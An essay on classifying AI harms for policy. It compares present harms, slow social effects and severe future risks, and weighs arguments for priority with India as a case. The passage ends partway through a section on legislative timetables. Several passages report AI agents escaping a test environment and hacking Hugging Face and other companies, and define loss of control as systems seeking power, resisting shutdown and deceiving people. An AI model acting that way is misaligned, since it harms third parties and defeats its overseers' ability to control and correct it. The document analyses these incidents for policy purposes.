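# Short-term and long-term AI harms in national policy debates, with India as a case

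## What short-term and long-term mean in debates about AI harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in many ways, and governments that want to limit the damage have to decide which harms to address first. Policy debates usually divide them into short-term and long-term harms. Short-term harms include faked videos and biased loan decisions. Long-term harms are supposed to come later, and some lawmakers and researchers think they are far more serious, while others think they are a distraction.

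The word "long-term" is used in two senses, and people rarely say which they mean. In much of the international debate, it refers to catastrophes, including human extinction, caused by AI systems more capable than today's. In accounts of India's Parliament, it has referred to jobs and schooling, as in *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, a review by the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras of the questions members asked in the winter session of 2024. An earlier paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), put unemployment and inequality under short-term priorities and reserved "long-term" for machines that outperform people at most mental tasks.

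Two legislators can agree that a law should cover long-term harms and still want quite different laws. One is worried about unemployment, including among graduates looking for a first job, and would be satisfied by a retraining scheme for office workers. The other is worried about a system escaping its operators' control and wants the state to test the most powerful models before their release. Neither policy would address the other legislator's concern.

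Dividing AI harms into three categories is more useful than dividing them into short-term and long-term. Present harms are injuries that AI systems in use today cause to identifiable people, through fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), biased decisions or loss of privacy. Slow social effects are changes that build up as people use AI, for example in employment, education and public trust. They often have no clear starting date and no single victim who could take a case to court. Severe future risks are very large or irreversible harms that could come from more capable AI, including mass attacks and loss of human control over an AI system. The most extreme of these are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

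### How two camps appeared

The idea that people who worry about AI fall into two camps took hold in the 2010s, but it has older roots. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces one camp back to I. J. Good, an early AI researcher who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far exceeded human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most of the field moved to narrow systems for single tasks, and many researchers came to think that talk of thinking machines hurt their reputations. The topic became respectable again after deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to produce striking results and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI that far surpasses humans.

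In 2015, Russell and colleagues could still cover both time frames in one research agenda, which used the same four technical headings (verification, validity, security and control) in its short-term and long-term halves. Nearly 7,000 people signed the open letter that grew out of the agenda.

The dispute was already starting that year, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", acknowledged that some experts were both, and proposed a reconciliation. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities and thought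 their separation was a mistake. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, thought the split looked "fuzzy" and worried that it would become real if enough people believed in it.

In 2023 the dispute moved from journals to open letters and the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter dealt with hypothetical risks and addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data and the concentration of power. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement asking governments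 to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued in June 2023 that talk of an AI doomsday benefited technology firms and let their executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that such critics wanted to set aside the question of existential risk or treat it as a matter for the distant future.

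The positions were closer than headlines made them seem. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. The Center for AI Safety also said it was crucial to address the harm people already suffer. Still, people continued to see the debate as one between two hostile camps.

Two studies have measured how well the division between futurists and presentists describes AI researchers. In one, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either "safety" (roughly the futurist side) or "ethics" (roughly the presentist side). But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had a mixed record by the study's keyword count, so many of them have worked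 on both subjects, or at least used the vocabulary of both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers and had a language model sort the 3,536 whose full text they could retrieve by how each dealt with the other field. The model classified 95.4% as disengagement and only 32 papers as radical confrontation. Some of that disengagement may be specialisation, since a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to mention the other field. The count also leaves out the open letters and social media posts where much of the dispute took place. But if these numbers are roughly right, the camps usually ignore each other.

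### Four things inside one distinction

Before the 2023 dispute, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had offered a diagnosis of why the argument goes in circles. In their view people who say "near-term" or "long-term" are bundling together four separate dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on the AI systems of today or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further into the future.
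- Certainty: whether to focus on effects that people understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree, but only the first two relate directly to time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as people's motives for choosing a subject. Ng's remark about Mars appealed to certainty, since he argued that nobody can work productively on the planet's problems when nobody has set foot there. Funders who concentrate on advanced AI appeal to extremity, on the grounds that its effects might reach more people and affect them more deeply.

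They also list how long consequences last among the things people mean by the labels, but don't give duration its own heading. It deserves attention because when an effect arrives doesn't determine how long it lasts.

Definitions in the literature often use one criterion for near-term issues and another for long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone examine a definition from a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which describes near-term issues as those society is grappling with today and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. The criterion changes from when a problem occurs to what AI can do. Slow social effects, such as a problem that today's AI causes over twenty years, fit neither category well. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected these effects, and give as examples the lasting inequality that unfair algorithms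 might produce and the gradual change in what people expect of privacy.

The mix-up also makes people argue past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom by citing a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that it would come soon. Etzioni was arguing about the date, but the disagreement was mostly over whether working on the problem now is important and likely to achieve anything.

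One objection is that the dimensions tend to be correlated, so two labels are a useful shorthand. Prunkl and Whittlestone partly agree, since they think anyone who wants to study the largest possible effects will probably have to accept some speculation. Whether the shorthand is good enough depends on how many real harms don't fit this pattern.

### Five harms on four dimensions

A legislature might have to consider five harms together. In the first, a caller uses an AI copy of a relative's voice to get money out of someone. In the second, an algorithm wrongly cuts off a person's welfare payments. In the third, software firms hire fewer beginners because AI does the work that beginners used to do. In the fourth, an AI system finds a weakness in the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. The fifth is loss of control, which the Center for AI Safety describes as AI systems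 pursuing flawed objectives, drifting from their original goals, seeking power, resisting shutdown or deceiving people.

The placements below are judgements, and some could move slightly without changing the result. Timing and duration share a column because both are about impact.

| Harm | Capability | Impact: when it falls and how long it lasts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Cheap tools in use today | At once; the money goes in minutes, the distrust of phone calls lingers | High | Small per case, with many cases |
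| Wrongful welfare denial | Today's systems, some of them quite simple | At once; missed food or treatment can mark a person for life | High | Grave for the person; wide if one system serves a whole state |
| Fewer entry-level software jobs | Today's coding tools and their successors | Over years; a lost start can affect a whole career | Medium; the size of the effect and its cause are hard to establish | Moderate for each person, spread over a large workforce |
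| AI-found weaknesses in encryption | The most capable current models | Within hours of an attack, or much later; lasts until engineers replace the scheme, and stolen secrets stay stolen | High that weaknesses exist to find, lower on who will exploit them | Potentially very large, since many services share the same schemes |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Mostly more capable systems than today's, for the severe cases | Date unknown; possibly permanent | Low and disputed for the severe cases | Up to human extinction |

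These harms cannot be placed in a single order from short-term to long-term, because different ways of measuring time can rank them differently. Harm to software jobs comes before harm to encryption if we measure by when AI becomes capable of causing each, because ordinary coding tools are enough to reduce hiring, whereas finding a flaw in a well-studied encryption scheme takes one of the strongest models. The order can reverse if we measure by how soon the damage follows, because an attacker with a working method can do damage the same day, while a shortage of trained programmers takes years to show.

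Ranking the five harms by how long their effects last changes the order again. Welfare denial needs the least advanced technology, but its effect on someone who goes without medicine may outlast the disruption from a broken encryption scheme that engineers replace in a year.

Fraud and loss of control fit the two-camp picture, but the three harms between them do not. Fraud is current, immediate, certain and small in each case, and loss of control is nearly the opposite on every count. This may be why the two are so often used as the standard examples.

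The three names fit the list better, though not perfectly. Fraud and welfare denial are present harms, and the decline in junior jobs is a slow social effect. A mass attack through broken encryption counts as a severe future risk because of its size, even though the capability to carry it out may already exist.

The extremity column also obscures a disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone define extremity by scale, so one wrongful denial counts as a small matter. US Vice President Kamala Harris objected to this way of counting in a speech on 1 November 2023, the day before she was due to take part in a global summit on AI safety. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Defining "existential" this broadly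 fails to distinguish a ruined life from the end of humanity, and policy needs that distinction. But her underlying point holds, because how badly a harm hurts each victim is a different quantity from how many victims it has, and ranking harms by total scale can obscure how badly each person is hurt.

### Why the labels mislead

Many "near-term" harms have existed for years. Crawford and Calo cited a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. They also cited a May 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the software mistakenly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*,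 call "near-term" inaccurate because bias, inequality and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future.

The label "long-term" can also mislead, because a harm described that way may arrive soon. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised the worried side as believing that superintelligent machines might be decades or centuries away but deserved action anyway. Bristow and colleagues, in a 2024 revision of their paper, wrote that failures to control AI might cause significant harm within the next decade, if they had not done so already. Encryption shows how quickly a subject can move from long-term to short-term. Russell and colleagues discussed it in the long-term half of their 2015 agenda, where they thought that cryptography favoured defenders over attackers. If a legislature had put the subject off because it was "long-term", nothing in the label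 would have shown that it needed to look again.

The words also carry a judgement about the people who use them. "Near-term", as Bristow and colleagues point out, can make those who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, and "long-term" lets the other side see itself as more far-sighted. "Safety" and "ethics" are no better as substitutes. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes the harm to a man whom the police arrest because of a bad facial-recognition match. Concern for people who will live centuries from now is also an ethical position, whatever its merits.

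## The case for putting present harms first

A legislature has time to pass only a limited number of laws in a session, and many researchers and campaigners think it should spend that time on the harms AI already causes. Some of them also think severe future risks are imaginary, but their argument doesn't depend on that, and its more careful defenders don't make that claim.

Organisations that have argued for putting present harms first include the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York; the journal Nature, in a June 2023 editorial; CEPS, a think tank in Brussels; and AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that focusing on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon", when the need is "to tackle near-term harms".

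The case for putting present harms first usually combines four arguments, though a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. First, present harms have documented victims. Second, the law works best on injuries that have already happened and for which someone can be held responsible. Third, companies benefit from talk of distant catastrophe. Fourth, the people AI harms now often have little political power.

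### Documented victims

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in May 2023 that AI's risks were "real and here now". The risks they listed included water use as well as biased decisions. In the institute's version of the comment, *No need to wait for the future*, they cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and complained that the data needed for a reliable total isn't public. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) points to more than a decade of evidence on automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice.

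When a harm is documented, legislators can check whether a law has reduced it, which they can't do for a law meant to prevent human extinction. ProPublica, for example, compared the software's predictions of reoffending with who went on to reoffend, and anyone could repeat the comparison after a reform to see whether it had helped.

The day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It pointed to the pandemic, which was still under way, and the war in Ukraine, which had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It also argued that if the signatories really believed current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

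Documentation covers only harms that have already happened and that somebody has measured. Waiting for the first case may be reasonable when governments can reverse the harm, but not when the harm is irreversible.

Slow social effects rarely have a single victim. If a parliament required one before giving a harm priority, it would have to move employment and education down its list along with loss of control, which few supporters of putting present harms first want.

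### Someone to hold liable

A court that hears a claim for damages generally wants to know what the injury was, who caused it and whether that party broke a duty. A person who loses welfare payments to a faulty algorithm can hope to answer all three questions, but nobody can answer them about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2023 objection to the pause letter, therefore wants existing laws to hold AI companies liable, and regards what the companies propose instead as "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to steer the rules that are supposed to bind them (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

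CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) makes a related argument, that good policymaking compares the costs and benefits of a proposed rule with those of doing nothing. Policymakers can make that comparison for AI in hiring, healthcare and public administration. CEPS praised the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators had provisionally agreed a few weeks earlier, for setting concrete rules on such uses.

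Liability, however, compensates people only after the harm, and only up to what the company can pay. After the worst cases there might be no claimant and no court. Governments therefore don't rely on lawsuits alone for aircraft safety; they require evidence that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. The AI Act similarly places duties on the makers of high-risk systems before they sell them. So CEPS already accepts that the law can act before an injury when people understand the risk well enough, but how well they must understand it remains in dispute.

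### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

The Nature editorial argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". An essay in Scientific American criticized the voluntary commitments on the most significant risks that AI executives made when they met President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023. It called the commitments "toothless" and said they addressed theoretical threats at the expense of real ones.

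Two years later, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) extended the charge to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Companies say that AGI is close and will solve problems such as climate change. This claim becomes an excuse for the energy their data centres use today, and for governments to do nothing about the systems they already have.

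*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), describes the incentive for companies to talk about extinction rather than present harms. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits. If it escapes control and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore worry about extinction in public without losing money this year, whereas a duty to fix a biased hiring tool costs money now.

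It is fairly plausible that companies benefit from talk of extinction, but harder to show that this talk delays regulation. Proponents' best example of delay is the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI in 2023 and 2024. Kak and Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. Loi and colleagues add that a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, had placed a staff member with one of the four senators leading the effort. This shows that the funder had access, but not that the Senate would have passed a law on biased algorithms if nobody had mentioned extinction, since legislatures often stall for other reasons. Researchers have since run experiments on whether one kind of harm draws attention from the other, and these are a better test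 than anecdotes about the Senate.

The motive behind a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) allowed in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian outlet Newslaundry, that the heads of AI companies may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but argued that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A company might also prefer that governments focus on present harms, because a law on whether it may train its next model could cost it far more than labelling synthetic video.

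A narrower version of the argument is that the language of catastrophe can hide who is responsible. I think this version is stronger, or at least easier to check.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and headlines described machines gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, countered in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. In her view, talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI both escape blame and advertise its models as extremely powerful. Her point holds even if the agents were as capable as the headlines implied, because a company that builds something dangerous is still responsible for containing it.

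### People with little political power

AI Now's *Artificial Power* describes automated systems as concentrating power among those who deploy them, with the worst effects on the most marginalised people. Someone who loses a welfare payment usually can't hire a lobbyist. If legislators respond to whoever lobbies them most, the harms these people suffer will get less attention than almost any other cause, so putting those harms first corrects an existing bias.

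*The AGI Mythology* also argues that when the subject changes to AGI, engineers are treated as the experts on everything, and workers only as people to whom a great transformation will happen. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Both groups know things about hospitals and schools that AI engineers don't.

One objection is that future people have even less political power, since they cannot vote. Poor people would also be among the victims of a mass attack or a loss of control over AI, and probably among those least able to protect themselves. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, but deny that a large enough benefit to them can outweigh violating someone's basic rights today.

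The moral case for putting present harms first is serious, but it supports guaranteeing people's rights more than it supports ranking present harms above long-term ones. A state can protect everyone's legal right to appeal an automated decision, whatever its other priorities, and still pay a team to test powerful models. The two compete for money and parliamentary time, but testing a model doesn't require the state to violate anyone's rights.

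### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The Nature editorial called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price thought this skipped the main question. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) set out a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics who set a catastrophe aside should therefore explain how improbable it is and how improbable it would need to be. Price thought Nature had neither the expertise nor the certainty to dismiss existential risk.

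Price gives no formula, but a simple version of the rule is to ignore a risk only when

$$p \times L < T,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the disaster, $L$ is the loss it would cause and $T$ is the largest expected loss that society is willing to disregard. The bar for $p$ is then $T/L$, so a loss a thousand times larger makes the bar a thousand times lower.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter standard for a technology that might threaten the whole species, using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as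 a crude upper limit. Under that standard, calling a catastrophe unlikely does little to address concerns about it.

Without naming Price, Loi and colleagues respond that the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts for their opinions, not from repeated trials like the probability of a coin landing heads. Putting such opinions into a calculation gives them a precision they don't have. They also object that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, will outweigh every present concern.

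Price had anticipated both points. To the first, Price's answer is that nobody had large statistical trials for the shuttle either, and that a government that does nothing is still choosing under uncertainty. The second resembles what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims the stakes are so high that even a tiny probability seems to be reason enough to obey. Price thinks this worry is reasonable in general but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

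Even if the calculation counts only the 8 billion people now alive, a 1% chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The 1% is only an illustration, and the objection that nobody knows the true figure still stands, but this uncertainty doesn't show that the risk is low enough to ignore.

CEPS made another argument based on discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. It accused longtermists, who hold that improving the far future should be a top priority, of setting the discount rate at zero. Discounting greatly reduces the weight of distant harms but has much less effect on near ones. At a rate of 3% a year, a harm a century away keeps about 5% of its weight, while a harm ten years away keeps about 74%. Discounting is therefore a good reason to care less about a catastrophe in the distant future, but not to ignore one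 that might come within a decade. CEPS also included in the discount rate the chance that a future effect never happens. An analyst can account for that chance separately, by counting a death in 2090 as equal to a death today and multiplying it by the probability that it occurs.

Critics still avoid Price's question. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), reported both remarks and replied that the real counter-argument was about the framing, not the numbers. He has a point that people who build AI aren't automatically the best judges of what it will do to society. But someone who rejects the 10% estimate might put the chance at one in a hundred or one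 in a billion, and those two estimates call for very different policies.

Price's objection shows that governments shouldn't dismiss severe future risks, but not that they should deal with them first. He wanted work on both present harms and future risks.

### A more moderate version

Much of the 2023 writing dismissed long-term harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter referred to "sci-fi" presented as science, and the essay in Scientific American referred to "imaginary scenarios". In January 2024 CEPS was a little milder, allowing "room for the long term", but it placed the danger in the very far future and complained that longtermists neglected climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to prevent.

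By September 2025 AlgorithmWatch's position was noticeably different. Loi and colleagues take "current, short-term, mid-term, as well as long-term risks" seriously, and reject AGI only as the sole focus of debate. They are willing to borrow forecasting methods, and they want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" alongside action on concrete harms. Their proposals are mostly about the present, and include assessing AI systems' effects on fundamental rights and investigating election misinformation, data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. Price's objection largely doesn't apply to this position, because Loi and colleagues don't tell anyone to stop talking about catastrophe.

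Loi and colleagues argue that near-term and long-term work could inform each other in theory, but will stay at odds as long as one side uses calculations in which extinction outweighs everything else. This describes some longtermist arguments fairly, but it doesn't fit well with people such as Brauner and Chan (2023), who took the extinction warning seriously in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* and wanted to discuss present harms too.

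These documents come from different organisations, so they don't prove that any one critic softened, and some critics haven't. Ball's article said the AI industry had imposed the extinction story. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI poses many real risks but called the end-of-the-world scenarios "absurd" and said the constant focus on them was making things worse. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Press* page summarised Khlaaf's contribution to a WIRED article as separating real concerns about AI safety from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". This is still a narrower criticism than in 2023, when critics often treated the whole subject of advanced AI as science fiction.

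### What 2026 changed

According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose writer discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, the Hugging Face attack was the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists further incidents, including Google's announcement that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems. These incidents show that agents can get out of their operators' control and do damage, which critics could still treat as hypothetical in 2023. They do not show that AI will cause human extinction.

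The argument that only present harms have documented victims is therefore much weaker than it was. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, and there is a record of what the agents did. The extreme cases remain undocumented, but a legislator who acts only on evidence now has some evidence about loss of control.

The argument from liability has also changed, but this one has become stronger. A court can hold OpenAI responsible, and Gebru's demand that existing law should apply to AI companies covers an escaped agent as well as a biased loan decision. Compensation would still be useless for a harm that nobody survives.

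The claim that talk of severe risk serves to postpone duties now looks weaker. On 31 July 2026, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident in calling for a congressional investigation and complained that companies were deploying powerful systems without legally binding standards. The signatories included the Black Voters Matter Fund, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, Consumer Action and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. They were using a severe risk to ask for duties sooner. The letter does not contradict Khlaaf's narrower complaint that stories about rogue machines shift blame away from companies, and its criticism of companies fits that complaint fairly well.

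The argument from political power does not depend on severe risks being speculative. The Hugging Face attack did not improve political representation for people who wrongly lose welfare payments, and they may find it harder to get a hearing if legislators spend the following year on runaway agents. A milder argument for starting with present harms also holds even if the severe risks are real. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points out that an AI system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions through an ordinary malfunction, without superintelligence, and that work on military misuse and other present concerns can also reduce longer-term dangers. How far this holds depends on the rule, since a right to appeal a loan decision does nothing to keep an agent inside its test environment.

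## The case for acting early on severe future risks

A person can accept that present harms are real and neglected and still want a legislature to start work on severe future risks this year. The case for doing so rests on irreversibility, scale and lead time, which people often conflate. An asteroid due to hit in 2090 could do vast and permanent damage, but if deflecting it took ten years, a parliament could wait decades before acting. If a comparable harm might arrive in five years and the law against it would take four to put in place, the parliament would need to start within a year.

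### No second attempt

Safety rules usually follow accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause, the regulator changes the rules, and later aircraft are safer. Price points out that people facing a novel risk can't learn by trial and error. Often this is only a handicap, because they can learn from the first failure. But if the first failure is bad enough, there may be nobody left to learn from it, or nobody able to change course.

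Most disasters aren't like that, so the claim needs an argument each time someone makes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent:

$$p_{\text{existential,cat}} = p_{\text{cat}} \times I_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of a catastrophe and $I_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that, if one happens, humanity never recovers. If $p_{\text{cat}}$ is 5% and $I_{\text{cat}}$ is 10%, the existential risk by this route is 0.5%. People have recovered from terrible events before, so anyone who thinks $I_{\text{cat}}$ is high has to explain what would prevent recovery.

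Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that loss of control is harder to recover from when a system actively resists correction than when it is merely unpredictable. They cite a scale with three degrees. In "deviation", the damage is small and people can soon stop it. In "bounded" loss of control, the damage is severe but people can still interrupt it. In "strict" loss of control, the damage is severe and very hard to interrupt. The argument from irreversibility applies mainly to strict loss of control. Even a disaster such as a cyberattack that blacked out a whole country would be easier to reverse, because engineers can restart a grid.

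In a 2019 interview, the AI researcher Rohin Shah took the more optimistic view that AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in enormous ones, and that people will learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that nobody knows how a future system might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. Shah's view is plausible, but it depends on somebody acting on the small failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluation group METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, as The Decoder reported.

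### A small chance of a vast loss

People who argue from scale rank harms by expected loss, $E = p \times L$, where $p$ is the probability of a harm and $L$ is its size. Price's rule is based on the same product.

Suppose, using invented figures, that faulty automated decisions about benefits and medical care will almost certainly cause 20,000 deaths in the next ten years, and that an AI-assisted attack on essential services would kill 10 million people if it happened in that period. The probability of the attack determines which harm has the larger expected loss.

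| Chance of the attack within ten years | Expected deaths from the attack | Harm with the larger expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | The attack |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | Neither |
| 0.02% | 2,000 | Faulty decisions |

Most people hear both 1% and 0.02% as "probably not", but moving from one to the other reverses the ranking. For human extinction, the break-even probability is far lower. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 400,000 chance gives an expected loss of 20,000 lives.

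The value of a law depends on how much loss it would prevent, so the harm with the larger expected loss isn't always the better target. Suppose a right of appeal would halve the deaths from faulty decisions, saving 10,000 lives, and a testing programme would cut the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.9%, also saving 10,000 lives in expectation. The two policies would then do equal good, even though the attack's expected death toll is five times larger. Advocates of early action therefore need to estimate what their proposals would achieve as well as how large the danger is.

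### Where the probabilities come from

Estimates of existential risk from AI vary so widely that they can support any ranking of AI harms. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus implied about a 3% chance of human extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100, according to March 2026 figures in an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

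In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such numbers. Like Loi and colleagues, they object that the figures are only personal judgements. They add that nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A high estimate from the experts was at least a hundred times a low one from the superforecasters. Participants spent the months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

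A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. An assessor would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore keep an excellent record for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

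This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 0.38% and 3%, but a weaker reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the argument, made by Martin Weitzman and other economists, that deep uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes justifies strong precaution because ordinary expected-loss calculations break down under such uncertainty. Forecasts can also be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, although predicting test scores is easier than predicting human extinction.

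Forecasts of less extreme events also seem less far-fetched. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. A government that distrusts every estimate of extinction risk could still prepare for an event on that scale.

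Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants AI risk handled like the heart attack, with the heavier burden on those who dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the courtroom standard, because they put the burden on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

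Each standard seems right for some measures. If a company has to report serious incidents and the danger turns out not to exist, it has only done some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, takes something valuable from many people, so it ought to meet a higher standard of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

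### Four years from proposal to enforcement

The argument from lead time needs no estimate of extinction at all. It needs only a harm that could arrive before the law does. Here is an invented but ordinary timetable for a law on advanced AI:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | A ministry proposes a bill and opens a consultation |
| January 2028 | The ministry introduces the bill in parliament |
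| January 2029 | Parliament passes it, after committee hearings and amendments |
| January 2030 | A new regulator has hired its staff and published the technical rules |
| January 2031 | The regulator can enforce the duties |

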